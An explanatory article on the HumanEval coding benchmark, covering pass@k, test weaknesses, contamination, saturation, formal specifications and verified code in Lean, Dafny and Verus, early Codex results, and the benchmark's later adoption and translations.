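# HumanEval and its verified-code successors as measures of AI capability

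## What a coding benchmark measures, and what a proof adds

HumanEval consists of 164 small programming problems in Python. OpenAI published it in 2021 to measure how well its AI models wrote code, and it became the standard measure of that skill. Researchers have since strengthened its tests and found its problems in models' training data, and scores have risen to near the maximum. Some researchers also rewrote the problems so that a program counts as correct only if it comes with a machine-checked proof. Writing a program together with such a proof is called verified code generation, or vericoding, and it relies on the software that mathematicians use to check theorems.

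A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading the answers, so that results from different models are comparable. HumanEval's score is roughly the share of problems for which a model's program passes a set of tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval as a way to measure models' "problem-solving capabilities". That claim goes well beyond the score, because it assumes that programs which pass the tests are correct, that the model worked them out instead of remembering them, and that short Python functions are a fair sample of the problems those capabilities should cover.

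Contamination and saturation can both make this inference wrong. A benchmark is contaminated when its problems or answers, exact or reworded, appear in a model's training data. Chen and colleagues wrote their problems by hand to avoid this, because their models had trained on a large fraction of the public code site GitHub. More than ten repositories there held solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the top that it no longer separates the best models. On 164 problems, models that solve 160 and 161 differ by 0.6 of a percentage point, and one badly worded problem can produce that gap.

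### One problem and its tests

Problem 42 of the set, `incr_list`, is about as easy as programming gets. The model receives the name of a function and a docstring, the short English description that Python programmers put at the top of a function. Here the docstring is "Return list with elements incremented by 1", with two worked examples, the first of which turns `[1, 2, 3]` into `[2, 3, 4]`. The reference solution, meaning the benchmark author's own program, has a single working line:

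```python
def incr_list(l: list):
    return [(e + 1) for e in l]
```

OpenAI's Codex model produced the same line with the letter `i` in place of `e`. This change doesn't affect the program's behaviour, which is a good reason to grade programs by running them instead of comparing them with the reference letter by letter. Chen and colleagues estimated a 0.9 probability that a single attempt by the model would pass.

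HumanEval runs each program against unit tests, each of which checks that the program returns the expected output for one chosen input. The copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, has three tests for the problem of adding one to every number in a list. The program must return an empty list when given an empty list, `[4, 3, 2]` when given `[3, 2, 1]`, and, when given a list of nine numbers between 0 and 123, a list with each number increased by one.

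Now take a wrong program:

```python
def incr_list(l: list):
    return [abs(e) + 1 for e in l]
```

This version strips the minus sign from each number before adding one, so on `[-4]` it returns `[5]` instead of `[-3]`. It passes all three tests and matches both docstring examples because none of them contains a negative number.

Adding a test with a negative number would catch this program, but not one that fails only on numbers above a million or only on lists of more than fifty elements. There are infinitely many possible lists, and the tests cover a handful. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) repeats an old observation that testing can typically show the presence of bugs but not their absence. How much this affects a score depends on the problem. Nobody trying to solve `incr_list` would use the absolute value by accident, so three tests are probably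 enough for it. On harder problems, an honest attempt can miss edge cases, and a small set of tests passes some of these incorrect programs.

### Specifications, strong and weak

A specification is a precise logical statement of what a program must do on every allowed input. For `incr_list` it has two clauses:

- the output has the same length as the input;
- for every position *i* in the list, output[*i*] = input[*i*] + 1.

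The program with the absolute value violates the second clause at `[-4]`. Nobody had to think of that input in advance, because the clause applies to every position in every list.

Conditions on the output, like these two, are postconditions. A specification may also have preconditions, which restrict the allowed inputs, and writing them down often exposes details that the English left open. The docstring of `incr_list` doesn't specify what kind of numbers the list holds. This is harmless in Python, where integers can grow without limit, but in a language with fixed-size integers the result may not fit. The guide to Verus, a verification tool for Rust programs, has an example function that multiplies an 8-bit integer by eight. An 8-bit integer runs from −128 to 127, so Verus rejects the function until the programmer adds a precondition that the input lie between −16 and 15. An 8-bit `incr_list`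 would likewise need a precondition to exclude 127.

Suppose the author of the specification had stopped after the first clause. "The output has the same length as the input" is true of every correct solution. It is also true of this:

```python
def incr_list(l: list):
    return l
```

The program does nothing, yet it meets the specification. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written postconditions, counts a postcondition as correct if no correct program violates it, and as incomplete if it leaves out some of the behaviour that matters. By these definitions, the length clause alone is correct but badly incomplete.

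*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) defines strong and weak specifications precisely enough for a machine to check. A specification is strong if it admits exactly one output for every allowed input, and weak if it admits more than one output for some allowed input. The full specification of `incr_list` is strong because any two outputs that satisfy it for a given input have the same length and agree at every position, so they are the same list. The length clause alone is weak because, for the input `[3, 2, 1]`, it admits any list of three integers.

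The tool shows that a specification is weak by finding a second program that also meets it and an input on which the two programs disagree. One case is a function that computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance. The source benchmark had labelled the function's specification strong, although it required only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462, but a program that always returns 0 also passes verification.

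People miss gaps in specifications too. In a set of 218 methods whose specifications human annotators had labelled, Silva and colleagues certified as weak 19 specifications that the annotators had called strong. They also describe IronFleet, a distributed system with a formal proof of correctness. Its code carried out each request exactly once, but its specification did not require this. When other researchers introduced a bug by disabling the part that removes duplicate requests, the system still verified.

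A specification that allows several outputs for the same input is defective only if the task has one right answer. "Return any divisor of *n*" has many, and its specification should allow them all. A specification that allows only one output can still be wrong. For example, requiring each element to increase by two fixes the output for every list, but `incr_list` is supposed to add one. Someone still has to judge whether the logic matches what the English meant, and Silva and colleagues say explicitly that their certificates do not settle this.

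*AlgoVeri* (2026) reproduces a specification from the benchmark of Bursuc and colleagues for the longest increasing subsequence, a textbook problem about the longest chain of rising elements in an array. The specification requires only that the result be between 0 and the length of the array, so a program that always returns 0 earns full credit. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five solved tasks for each language and data source and judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poor translations of the originals. They add that these are still valid tasks, though not the intended ones. Such tasks can still serve as exercises in proving, but a proof that the constant 0 meets this specification is no evidence that a model can find an increasing subsequence.

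When models write the specifications themselves, the gaps can be harder to spot. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests how well models turn problem statements into formal specifications. One task called for pairs of numbers with no common factor greater than 1, but GPT-5.3-Codex required only that the two numbers not both be even. This condition correctly excludes (4, 6) but wrongly allows (3, 6), which share the factor 3.

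### A program's correctness as a theorem

Put a program next to a specification and the result is a claim with a definite truth value: for every list of integers, this program's output has the properties listed. That claim is a theorem, if it is true, in the same sense as a statement about prime numbers. Here it is in Lean, which is a programming language and also a proof assistant, meaning software that checks every step of a formal proof:

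```lean
def incrList (l : List Int) : List Int :=
  l.map (fun e => e + 1)

theorem incrList_correct (l : List Int) :
    (incrList l).length = l.length ∧
    ∀ i, i < l.length → (incrList l)[i]! = l[i]! + 1
```

The first two lines are the program, and the rest is the statement to prove, with `∧` for "and" and `∀` for "for every". A proof goes by induction on the list. Both clauses hold for the empty list, since there are no positions to check. For a longer list, the program adds one to the first element, and the remaining elements form a shorter list, for which the induction has already established the claim. These two steps cover infinitely many inputs. If the program with the absolute value is used instead, the statement is false, so no proof of it exists. With the length clause alone and the do-nothing program, the proof in Lean is the single word `rfl`, which means that the two sides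 are the same.

HumanEval consists of English descriptions, Python programs and unit tests, with no formal mathematics. Later versions of its problems connect it to formal proof. Reservoir's *Verified hand-written Lean solutions to HumanEval* is a collection of programs with proofs, modelled on a similar project for Verus. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) restates 161 of the 164 problems as Lean specifications. Once a coding problem is in this form, a checker built for mathematics can grade solutions to it, and an AI system that searches for mathematical proofs can attempt it.

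AI systems that write formal mathematical proofs have become strong. Bursuc and colleagues base their optimism about verified code on the analogy with formal mathematics. They cite a prover that in August 2025 scored 99.6% on a well-known set of formal mathematics problems, where the best result a year earlier had been about 50%. On Lean's public leaderboard for hard mathematical problems, where software verifies every submitted solution, Axiom Prover, from the company Axiom Math, ranks first with 264 problems solved.

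A prover in mathematics starts from a fixed statement, but in verified code generation the model also writes the program, and so chooses which theorem it will have to prove. Thakur and colleagues note that this has no well-studied counterpart in mathematics. A clumsy program can be correct but hard to reason about, and Bursuc and colleagues let their models rewrite the program between attempts to make the proof easier. They also suspect that models did worse in Lean than in other languages because most of the models' Lean training was on pure mathematics.

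### Proof assistants and automated verifiers

In Lean, a person or model builds a proof with commands called tactics, each of which reduces the current goal to simpler ones. Some tactics complete many steps automatically, but the person or model still directs the proof. Automated program verifiers include Dafny, a programming language with built-in specifications, and Verus, a similar tool for Rust. The programmer writes the code and the specification, the verifier turns them into logical formulas, and a program called an SMT solver tries to prove the formulas without further help.

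It often needs some help anyway. Leino (2017), in *Accessible Software Verification with Dafny*, describes the arrangement: the user supplies ingredients such as loop invariants, and the verifier "fills in the proof glue". A loop invariant is a statement that holds before the loop starts and after every pass through it. `incr_list` with a loop looks like this in Dafny:

```dafny
method IncrList(l: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
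  ensures |r| == |l|
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |l| ==> r[i] == l[i] + 1
{
  r := [];
  for k := 0 to |l|
    invariant |r| == k
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> r[i] == l[i] + 1
  {
    r := r + [l[k] + 1];
  }
}
```

The `ensures` lines are the specification. The `invariant` lines state that after *k* passes the output has *k* elements, all of them correct. The solver checks that this holds when *k* is 0 and that each pass preserves it. At the end, *k* equals the length of the list, so the invariant becomes the specification. This is the same induction as in the Lean proof. Without the two `invariant` lines, the program would still be correct, but Dafny could no longer verify it. Language models can write these hints too. *AutoVerus* (Yang, Li et al., 2024) presents a group of model-driven agents that generate proofs for Rust code in Verus.

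Both kinds of tool let users skip a proof. In Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and in Verus, `assume(false)` lets a programmer "prove" that 2 + 2 = 5. People use them as placeholders while they work. A benchmark has to check every submission for them, or it will award points for missing proofs.

Requiring proofs does not protect a benchmark from saturation. DafnyBench has 782 tasks. In each, the model receives a program with its specification and must supply only what the verifier needs to accept it. The best score was 68% in June 2024. In 2025, Bursuc and colleagues reported 89% for a single model, and 96% of the tasks were solved by at least one of the models they tried.

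A program that fails a sound unit test is wrong, but a verifier may also reject a correct program because an invariant is missing or the solver ran out of time. Bursuc and colleagues found that models wrote programs easily and had more trouble with the proofs, so a model can score low on a verified benchmark even if its code is mostly correct.

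## 2021: HumanEval and the pass@k score

Chen and colleagues released HumanEval on July 7, 2021, with the first results for Codex, a GPT language model they had trained further on public GitHub code. Most researchers at the time graded a model's program by comparing its text with a reference solution. Chen and colleagues ran the programs instead, and they worked out a better way to turn many attempts at a problem into one score.

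### Grading code by its resemblance to a reference

The strictest textual comparison counts only exact matches. BLEU, a looser measure from machine translation, calculates how many of the short word sequences in a candidate also occur in a reference, and penalizes candidates that are too short. It works reasonably well for translation because two good translations of a sentence usually share many phrases. It is less suited to programs, because one wrong variable can break a program that otherwise matches the reference, and two correct solutions may share hardly any lines.

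*CodeBLEU* (Ren, Guo et al., 2020) gives an example of each problem. A function that should have returned the mean of an array returned `x` instead of `y` and still scored 95.47 out of 100. A correct function that differed from its reference only in the name of a local variable scored below 76. Ren and colleagues kept the textual comparison and added comparisons of the code's structure and of where each variable gets its value.

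Other researchers had begun to test generated code by running it. In *SPoC* (2019), Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues translated pseudocode into C++ and pointed out that `if (b)` and `if (b == true)` do the same thing when `b` is a truth value, although the text differs. In *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (2020), Lachaux, Rozière and colleagues trained a model whose translations from C++ to Java matched the reference exactly only 3.1% of the time but returned the expected outputs 60.9% of the time.

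Lachaux and colleagues also concluded that BLEU tracks correctness poorly. Their results are weak evidence for this, since the six translation directions they tested rank in the same order by BLEU as by correctness. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence. APPS is a collection of 10,000 problems from programming websites. On its interview-level problems, GPT-Neo solved 0.57% and a much smaller GPT-2 solved 0.33%, yet GPT-2 had the higher BLEU score, 29.7 against 29.1. BLEU also rose from the easy problems to the hard ones, while the share of solved problems fell.

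Chen and colleagues checked this on HumanEval by computing BLEU scores for programs that their largest Codex model wrote. For four randomly chosen problems, they plotted the scores of programs that passed the tests against those of programs that failed, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. A program that fails a test must behave differently from the reference solution, yet it could score as high as one that passes, so a model's BLEU score could rise without the model writing more working programs. They also argued for using tests because programmers already judge code that way, and new code usually has to pass tests before it joins a project.

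### The 164 problems

Chen and colleagues report an average of 7.7 unit tests per problem. Liu, Xia and colleagues later counted an average of 9.6, with a median of 7 and a range from 1 to 105, in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023). They also found errors in some of the reference solutions.

As with `incr_list`, the model sees only the top of a function, down to the docstring, and has to write the rest. Codex was trained to continue text, so after finishing the function it often went on to write another. Chen and colleagues therefore cut its output at the first line that started a new function, class, comment, `if` or `print` at the left margin. They say the problems test language comprehension, reasoning, algorithms and simple mathematics, and that some are comparable to easy software interview questions.

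In its description of the dataset on Hugging Face, OpenAI says the problems were handwritten "to ensure" that they were not in any model's training set. Chen and colleagues were more careful, noting that handwritten problems are not guaranteed to be new. Many programmers had surely already thought of tasks like adding one to every number in a list.

HumanEval was the smallest of three Python benchmarks that appeared between May and August 2021. APPS problem descriptions average 293 words, and the problems in its test half average 21.2 tests each. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Google researchers, introduced MBPP, which has 974 short tasks from crowdworkers. Each task comes with three tests that the model can read before it answers.

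Running thousands of model-written programs is risky because any of them might delete files or contact a server. Chen and colleagues ran them inside gVisor, software that gives a program an imitation of the machine's resources, and used firewall rules to block all network traffic that the experiment did not need. OpenAI's public grading software, *human-eval*, ships with the line that executes the programs disabled, so that users have to read a warning before they enable it.

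Automatic tests made grading fast. The example run in OpenAI's instructions grades 32,800 programs, 200 for each problem, in about 16 minutes. Chen and colleagues also trained a version of Codex for the reverse task, writing docstrings for existing code. No automatic test exists for an English description, so they graded the docstrings by hand. This took so long that they graded only 1,640, ten for each problem.

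### Deriving pass@k

Codex can write a different program each time it receives the same problem. Let *p* be the probability that a single attempt at a problem passes its tests. The chance that *k* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Pass@k is the average of this probability over all 164 problems. Because *p* is unknown, researchers have to estimate pass@k from samples.

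The simplest way is to generate exactly *k* programs for each problem and report the share of problems for which at least one program passed. This is right on average but noisy, because each problem contributes either 0 or 1, and one lucky program can change which. Chen and colleagues generated *n* = 200 programs per problem instead and counted the number *c* that passed. They then calculated how likely it is that a random choice of *k* of these programs includes at least one that passed. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose *k* programs from *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of these choices contain only failures. This gives the estimate for one problem:

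```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

If fewer than *k* programs failed, every choice includes a success and the estimate is 1.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. Any group of *k* programs out of the *n* is a set of *k* independent attempts, so all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The fraction in the formula is the share of all groups of *k* that contain only failures. Averaging over the groups reduces the noise but leaves the expected value at (1 − *p*)^*k*.

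A simple but flawed way to compute pass@k is to estimate *p* as *c*/*n*, the share of programs that passed, and put that into 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a problem, 3 of them pass, and we want pass@5.

- The shortcut gives 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832.
- There are 252 ways to choose 5 programs from 10, and 21 ways to choose 5 from the 7 failures. The formula gives 1 − 21/252 = 0.917.

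The true *p* is unknown in this example, so we need a smaller case with a known *p* to show which answer is better. If *p* is one half, the true pass@2 is 0.75. When two programs are generated to estimate it, both fail a quarter of the time, exactly one passes half of the time, and both pass a quarter of the time. The shortcut gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these three cases, a weighted average of 0.625. The formula gives 0, 1 and 1, a weighted average of 0.75.

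Chen and colleagues explain that the error arises because the shortcut is equivalent to drawing programs from the pool and putting each one back before the next draw. The same failed program can therefore count as two attempts, whereas a real second attempt would have a new chance of passing. The error shrinks as *n* grows, but they found that a small error remained even when *n* was more than five times *k*. A model scored with the shortcut could therefore appear to improve only because someone generated more samples from it.

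Computing the formula directly is awkward because C(200, 100) is about 9 × 10⁵⁸. The paper's script avoids such large numbers by multiplying a series of fractions. In the example with ten programs, the product is 3/8 × 4/9 × 5/10 = 1/12, the same as 21/252.

The choice of *k* changes which problems most affect the score. Besides the 0.9 for `incr_list`, Chen and colleagues give Codex's chance of passing in one attempt for two harder problems: 0.17 for a function that sums the odd numbers in even positions of a list, and 0.005 for a function that reverses a simple text encoding. Pass@1 on these three problems would be 0.36. With 100 attempts, Codex is practically certain to solve the first two, and its chance of solving the third rises to 0.39, so pass@100 would be 0.80. A model can thus have a high pass@100 even if it almost never solves the harder problems on the first try.

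Pass@k requires *n* to be the number of independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluations of coding agents (models that work in a loop with tools) that use the number of unit tests instead. Under that method, a single program that passes 4 of 10 tests gets a pass@5 of 0.976, although it is one failed attempt. The paper demonstrates the effect on synthetic data, so it does not show how common the mistake is.

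Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) object to ranking models by pass@k in *Don't Pass@k*. They ranked eleven models on four sets of competition mathematics problems. Rankings by pass@2, pass@4 and pass@8 took more attempts to settle than rankings by average accuracy, and on two of the sets they often failed to settle within 80 attempts. However, the researchers treated the ranking by average accuracy after 80 attempts as the correct one. Pass@8 measures something different, so part of the disagreement may reflect that difference rather than too few attempts. Their objection doesn't apply to pass@1, which is the same as average accuracy.

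### Temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and draws each from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the model favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token, so a hundred attempts at a problem all produce the same program. At higher temperatures the programs differ more, and more of them contain mistakes.

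Extra variety mostly lowers pass@1, because it leads the model away from its best guess. It can raise pass@100, which counts a problem as solved if any of 100 programs passes, because an unlikely program may be right when the most likely one is wrong. The best temperature therefore rises with *k*. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Austin and colleagues saw the same pattern in a much larger Google model, where higher temperatures already gave better results within ten attempts.

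As a result, a model's pass@1 and pass@100 scores may come from different temperature settings, and a user who picks one may not get both scores. A comparison between models is also fair only if the evaluators tuned the temperature for each model.

### The first results

GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, solved 0% of the problems. The largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% with one attempt each. These are the scores that Chen and colleagues reported for some of the models, in percent:

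| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabnine (commercial autocomplete tool) | 2.6 | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | 6.4 | 11.3 | 21.4 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 11.6 | 15.7 | 27.7 |
| Codex, 300 million | 13.2 | 20.4 | 36.3 |
| Codex, 2.5 billion | 21.4 | 35.4 | 59.5 |
| Codex, 12 billion | 28.8 | 46.8 | 72.3 |

Their summary gives slightly lower figures for two of these, 11.4% for GPT-J with one attempt and 70.2% for the largest Codex with 100.

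Training on code mattered more than size. GPT-J and GPT-Neo scored well above GPT models of similar size because 8% of their training text was GitHub code. Codex was trained on 159 gigabytes of Python, and its 300-million-parameter version did about as well as GPT-J, which is twenty times larger. Chen and colleagues had expected Codex to benefit from starting with a GPT model already trained on English text. It learned faster, but to their surprise it ended up no better than a model trained on code from scratch.

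The gap between the columns also shows how unevenly the difficulty was spread. If the largest Codex model had the same 28.8% chance of solving every problem, it would have solved about 97% of them within ten attempts. It actually solved 46.8%, so its chance must have been high on some problems and close to zero on many others.

Generating 200 programs per problem removes most of the sampling noise, but the score is still uncertain because HumanEval has only 164 problems. If we treat them as a random sample of similar problems, the standard error of a 28.8% score could be as large as 3.5 percentage points. That is small compared with the gap between GPT-3 and Codex, but not compared with the gap between GPT-J and the 300-million-parameter Codex model.

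The Codex model that scored 28.8% on HumanEval did much worse on APPS. With one worked example added to each prompt, it solved 4.1% of the introductory problems and 0.02% of the competition problems in one attempt. Many APPS problems require a whole program that reads input and prints output, while Codex was trained mostly on other kinds of code.

Chen and colleagues then trained Codex on problems that looked more like HumanEval. They collected about 10,000 from programming contest and interview preparation sites. They built about 40,000 more from functions in open-source projects by recording the functions' inputs and outputs while the projects' own tests ran. To remove ambiguous or impossible problems, they had Codex attempt each one 100 times and dropped those it never solved. The resulting model, Codex-S, scored 37.7% with one attempt per problem. Across model sizes, this training added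 an average of 6.5 percentage points to pass@1 and 15.1 to pass@100. HumanEval scores alone can't show whether the gain came from a general improvement in programming, practice with the format of the test, or both.

### Choosing the right program

Codex-S solved 77.5% of the problems when it had 100 attempts at each. This score assumes that a correct program can be picked out of the hundred by what Chen and colleagues call an oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests. A programmer who uses the model for autocompletion has no such tests and wants to see only one suggestion.

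The Codex researchers tried to choose a program without running the tests. The best method averaged the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each token in a program, and kept the program with the highest average. Codex-S solved 44.5% of the problems this way. Choosing perfectly among a hundred programs, instead of taking one at random, would raise the score by about 40 percentage points, and this method raised it by about 7. Adding up the logarithms instead of averaging them sometimes did worse than choosing at random. The sum falls with every extra token, so it favours short programs. The researchers also tried choosing the program from which their docstring-writing model could best reconstruct the original docstring, which beat a random choice but not the averaging method.

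A few visible tests help much more. Each APPS problem description includes three examples of inputs with their correct outputs. Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 programs for each problem, kept those that got all three examples right, and submitted one of them. On the introductory problems, this raised Codex's score from 4.1% to 22.8%, while a perfect choice among all 1,000 would have reached 25.0%. Assuming an oracle is therefore less unrealistic when the user can supply examples, though generating a thousand programs for each problem takes a lot of computation.

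Kulal and colleagues, whom Chen and colleagues credit with the pass@k metric, had built this restriction into their evaluation. Their system could try up to 100 programs against public tests, but it could submit only one, which also had to pass hidden tests. By contrast, pass@k uses the same tests to select a program and to grade it.

Some users need a model that is right every time. Alongside pass@k, *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) lists a measure that counts a problem as solved only if all *k* attempts are correct. The model that passed with 3 of 10 programs has an estimated 0.53 chance of passing at least once in two attempts, and a 0.07 chance of passing both times.

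### Where Codex failed

HumanEval's docstrings are mostly short, so Chen and colleagues built a separate set of problems to test how Codex handles longer instructions. They wrote 13 simple operations on a piece of text, such as "convert the string to lowercase" or "remove every third character from the string", each of which takes one line of Python. They then chained several operations in one docstring. Each additional operation cut the pass rate of the largest Codex model by a factor of roughly two to three. At that rate, the model would solve a chain of five operations between 16 and 81 times less often than a single one.

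Chen and colleagues contrast this with a human programmer, who should be able to program a chain of any length if they can program a chain of two operations. Few people would ask for such an artificial function, but because no single step is hard, the chains isolate a weakness that would barely show in a score on short problems.

Codex also lost track of which operation applied to which variable. One prompt asked for a function of four numbers, `x`, `y`, `z` and `w`, that adds 3 to `y`, subtracts 4 from both `x` and `w`, and returns the product of all four. Codex wrote:

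```python
t = y + 3
u = x - 4
v = z * w
return v
```

The program never subtracted 4 from `w`, and it returned the product of only two of the numbers. For the inputs 5, 1, 2 and 6, it returns 12 instead of 16. In other cases Codex called functions or used variables that did not exist. Chen and colleagues expected a strong student who had finished an introductory programming course to solve more of HumanEval than Codex did, though they did not test this with students. Codex had trained on hundreds of millions of lines of code, and such a student would have seen only a tiny fraction of that amount.

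Another experiment showed that Codex's performance on the same problems depended on the preceding text. Chen and colleagues wrote subtly buggy solutions to 30 HumanEval problems, then placed three solved examples before each new problem, with either correct or buggy solutions. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and an explicit instruction to write correct code helped only a little. The gap was wider for larger models. Chen and colleagues took this as evidence that Codex was continuing the text in the style it had been given, even when it could write better code.

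## 2021 to 2023: how HumanEval became a standard measure of capability

Chen, Tworek and colleagues built HumanEval to test Codex, and other developers soon adopted it. *CodeGeeX* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2023) lists ten language models from 2021 and 2022 that can write code, with the benchmarks for each. HumanEval is the only benchmark listed for all ten, and four of the models have no other. APPS and MBPP are listed for two models each.

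### Why developers chose it

HumanEval became a standard measure partly because it was convenient. Anyone could download the problems and the grading software, and grading took minutes. Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2022), in *MultiPL-E*, found that pass@1 stabilized after about 20 programs per problem, so a usable score needed about 3,300 short programs. They chose to translate HumanEval into other programming languages because its problems are varied, all of them have tests, and the functions take and return simple data such as numbers and lists. They also translated MBPP, which was easier in 51 of 57 combinations of model and language. They concluded that HumanEval was at least as good an indicator of a model's performance as MBPP, with fewer than half as many problems.

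HumanEval's difficulty also suited the models of the time. In *CodeT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested code-davinci-002, a successor to the first Codex models. With one attempt per problem, it solved 47.0% of HumanEval, 27.2% of the introductory problems in APPS and 1.8% of the APPS competition problems. On CodeContests, a set of 165 contest problems, it solved 0.7%, or about one problem, so that test couldn't rank weaker models.

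Developers of general-purpose models used HumanEval too. *LLaMA* (2023), from Meta, reported HumanEval scores alongside results on tests of common sense, reading and mathematics. The LLaMA models scored from 10.5% to 23.7%, depending on size. To compare them with Google's PaLM, Meta's researchers read PaLM's scores off Google's charts where they had no exact figures.

A month later, OpenAI published the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Its main table of academic benchmarks has seven rows, and HumanEval is the only one about programming:

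| System | HumanEval score |
|---|---|
| PaLM | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 48.1% |
| GPT-3.5 with CodeT | 65.8% |
| GPT-4 | 67.0% |

The third score comes from a more elaborate procedure. Chen, Zhang and colleagues had code-davinci-002 write 100 programs for each problem, along with its own tests. They ran every program on every test and grouped the programs that passed the same tests. Then they multiplied the number of programs in each group by the number of tests those programs passed, and submitted one program from the group with the highest product. The method relies on wrong programs usually being wrong in different ways, so that the programs in a large group are probably correct. It raised the score from 47.0% to 65.8%, slightly below what GPT-4 scored without any such procedure. A perfect choice among the 100 programs would have reached 92.1%.

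Scores for the same model could also differ widely. When Liu and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the original HumanEval tests, it scored 88.4%, 21 points above OpenAI's figure. That difference is larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in OpenAI's table. OpenAI's figure may be lower partly because it tested the base model, before the training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

Developers still used the score as shorthand for coding skill. In July 2023, Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude 2* (2023), claimed "greatly improved coding skills" and cited only one benchmark result as support, a rise on HumanEval from 56.0% to 71.2%. A month later, Meta's *Code Llama* (2023) reported HumanEval scores of up to 67% for its new open models. *A Survey of Neural Code Intelligence* (2024) describes HumanEval as a primary tool for evaluating code generation. The benchmark remained in use even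 after the best models scored above 90% and it was no longer useful for comparing them. *daVinci-LLM* (2026), a study of how to train language models, still includes it and calls it a standard benchmark.

### The same problems in other programming languages

HumanEval covers only Python, but translating most of a problem into another language doesn't require solving it again. Cassano and colleagues wrote 18 small translation programs, one for each target language. Each converts the function's name and arguments, the unit tests, the English description and, where the language requires them, the data types. It leaves out the function's body, which the model has to write.

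The tests have to be adapted because languages represent data differently. Python has both lists and tuples, which are lists that cannot be changed. JavaScript has no standard tuple, so both become arrays. Python's `==` compares two lists element by element, while the JavaScript tests import a library function for this. The descriptions also change. For Perl, "dictionary" becomes "hash" and "return True" becomes "return 1". Spelling mistakes in the original stay. Cassano and colleagues dropped three problems whose prompts contain extra Python functions and replaced random tests with fixed ones in two others. They could not translate up to five problems into some languages with strict types.

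For HumanEval-X, Zheng and colleagues rewrote all 164 problems by hand in C++, Java, JavaScript and Go. With the Python originals, this makes 820 pairs of problems and solutions. They also adapted the tests to each language, because literal copies of the Python tests would have failed correct programs. For example, Python's function for writing a number in binary puts `0b` in front and Java's does not, so the Java tests omit it. Python also rounds 2.5 to 2, while the other languages round it to 3.

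*HumanEval-XL* (Peng, Chai and Li, 2024) also varied the human language of the problem descriptions. It has 22,080 prompts, 80 for each combination of 23 human languages and 12 programming languages.

Code-davinci-002 solved 45.9% of HumanEval's Python problems and did about as well on Cassano and colleagues' translations into JavaScript, C++, Scala and TypeScript. It also scored above 40% in Lua, which accounts for only 0.2% of activity on GitHub. Small differences between languages mean little, though, because scores also depend on how the translator formats the prompt. A different comment style raised the score in Racket by 1.9 points and lowered it in PHP by 3.1. Leaving out the lines that name a function's arguments lowered the score in Perl by 8 points.

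Cassano and colleagues also concluded that any Python solutions in the model's training data had made a negligible difference to its score. The model did as well on the JavaScript problems as on the Python ones, even though the JavaScript problems were new and it could not have seen their solutions. This is weak evidence of no contamination effect, because a model that remembers a Python solution may be able to translate it. Zheng and colleagues found that CodeGen, a model with 16 billion parameters, solved 18.4% of the JavaScript problems from their descriptions and 43.4% when given the Python solutions instead.

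### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI also used HumanEval to test whether it could forecast a model's abilities from much smaller models. Researchers already knew that a language model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as training compute, the amount of calculation in training, grows. OpenAI wanted to forecast something easier to interpret, and chose the pass rate on HumanEval. It found that smaller models approximately followed this law:

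```
−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = a · C^(−k)
```

Here *C* is the training compute, and pass_rate(*C*) is the chance that a model with that much compute solves a given problem in one attempt. E_P is the average over a set of problems *P*. The positive constants *a* and *k* come from fitting the curve to the smaller models. This *k* is unrelated to the number of attempts in pass@k. The logarithm of a pass rate below 1 is negative, so the minus sign makes the left side positive. The left side is zero when the model always solves every problem.

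The law says that each tenfold increase in compute divides the left side by the same factor. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that three small models have values of 3.2, 1.6 and 0.8. Each tenfold increase halves the value, so *k* is about 0.30. Continuing the pattern gives this forecast:

| Share of the large model's compute | Value of the left side | Typical pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 3.2 | 4% |
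| 1/10,000 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.8 | 45% |
| 1/100 (extrapolated) | 0.4 | 67% |
| 1/10 (extrapolated) | 0.2 | 82% |
| 1 (extrapolated) | 0.1 | 90% |

The last column converts each value back into a pass rate (for example, e^(−0.1) is about 0.90). This "typical" rate is a geometric mean, which is much more sensitive to low values than an ordinary average. If a model solves one problem 99% of the time and another 1%, its ordinary average is 50%, but the geometric mean is about 10%.

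A pass rate of zero has no finite logarithm, so OpenAI restricted the law to problems that every model in the fit solved at least once, given a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six buckets by how well smaller models did on them. It then registered its predictions before GPT-4's training finished, using only information from before training began and models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute.

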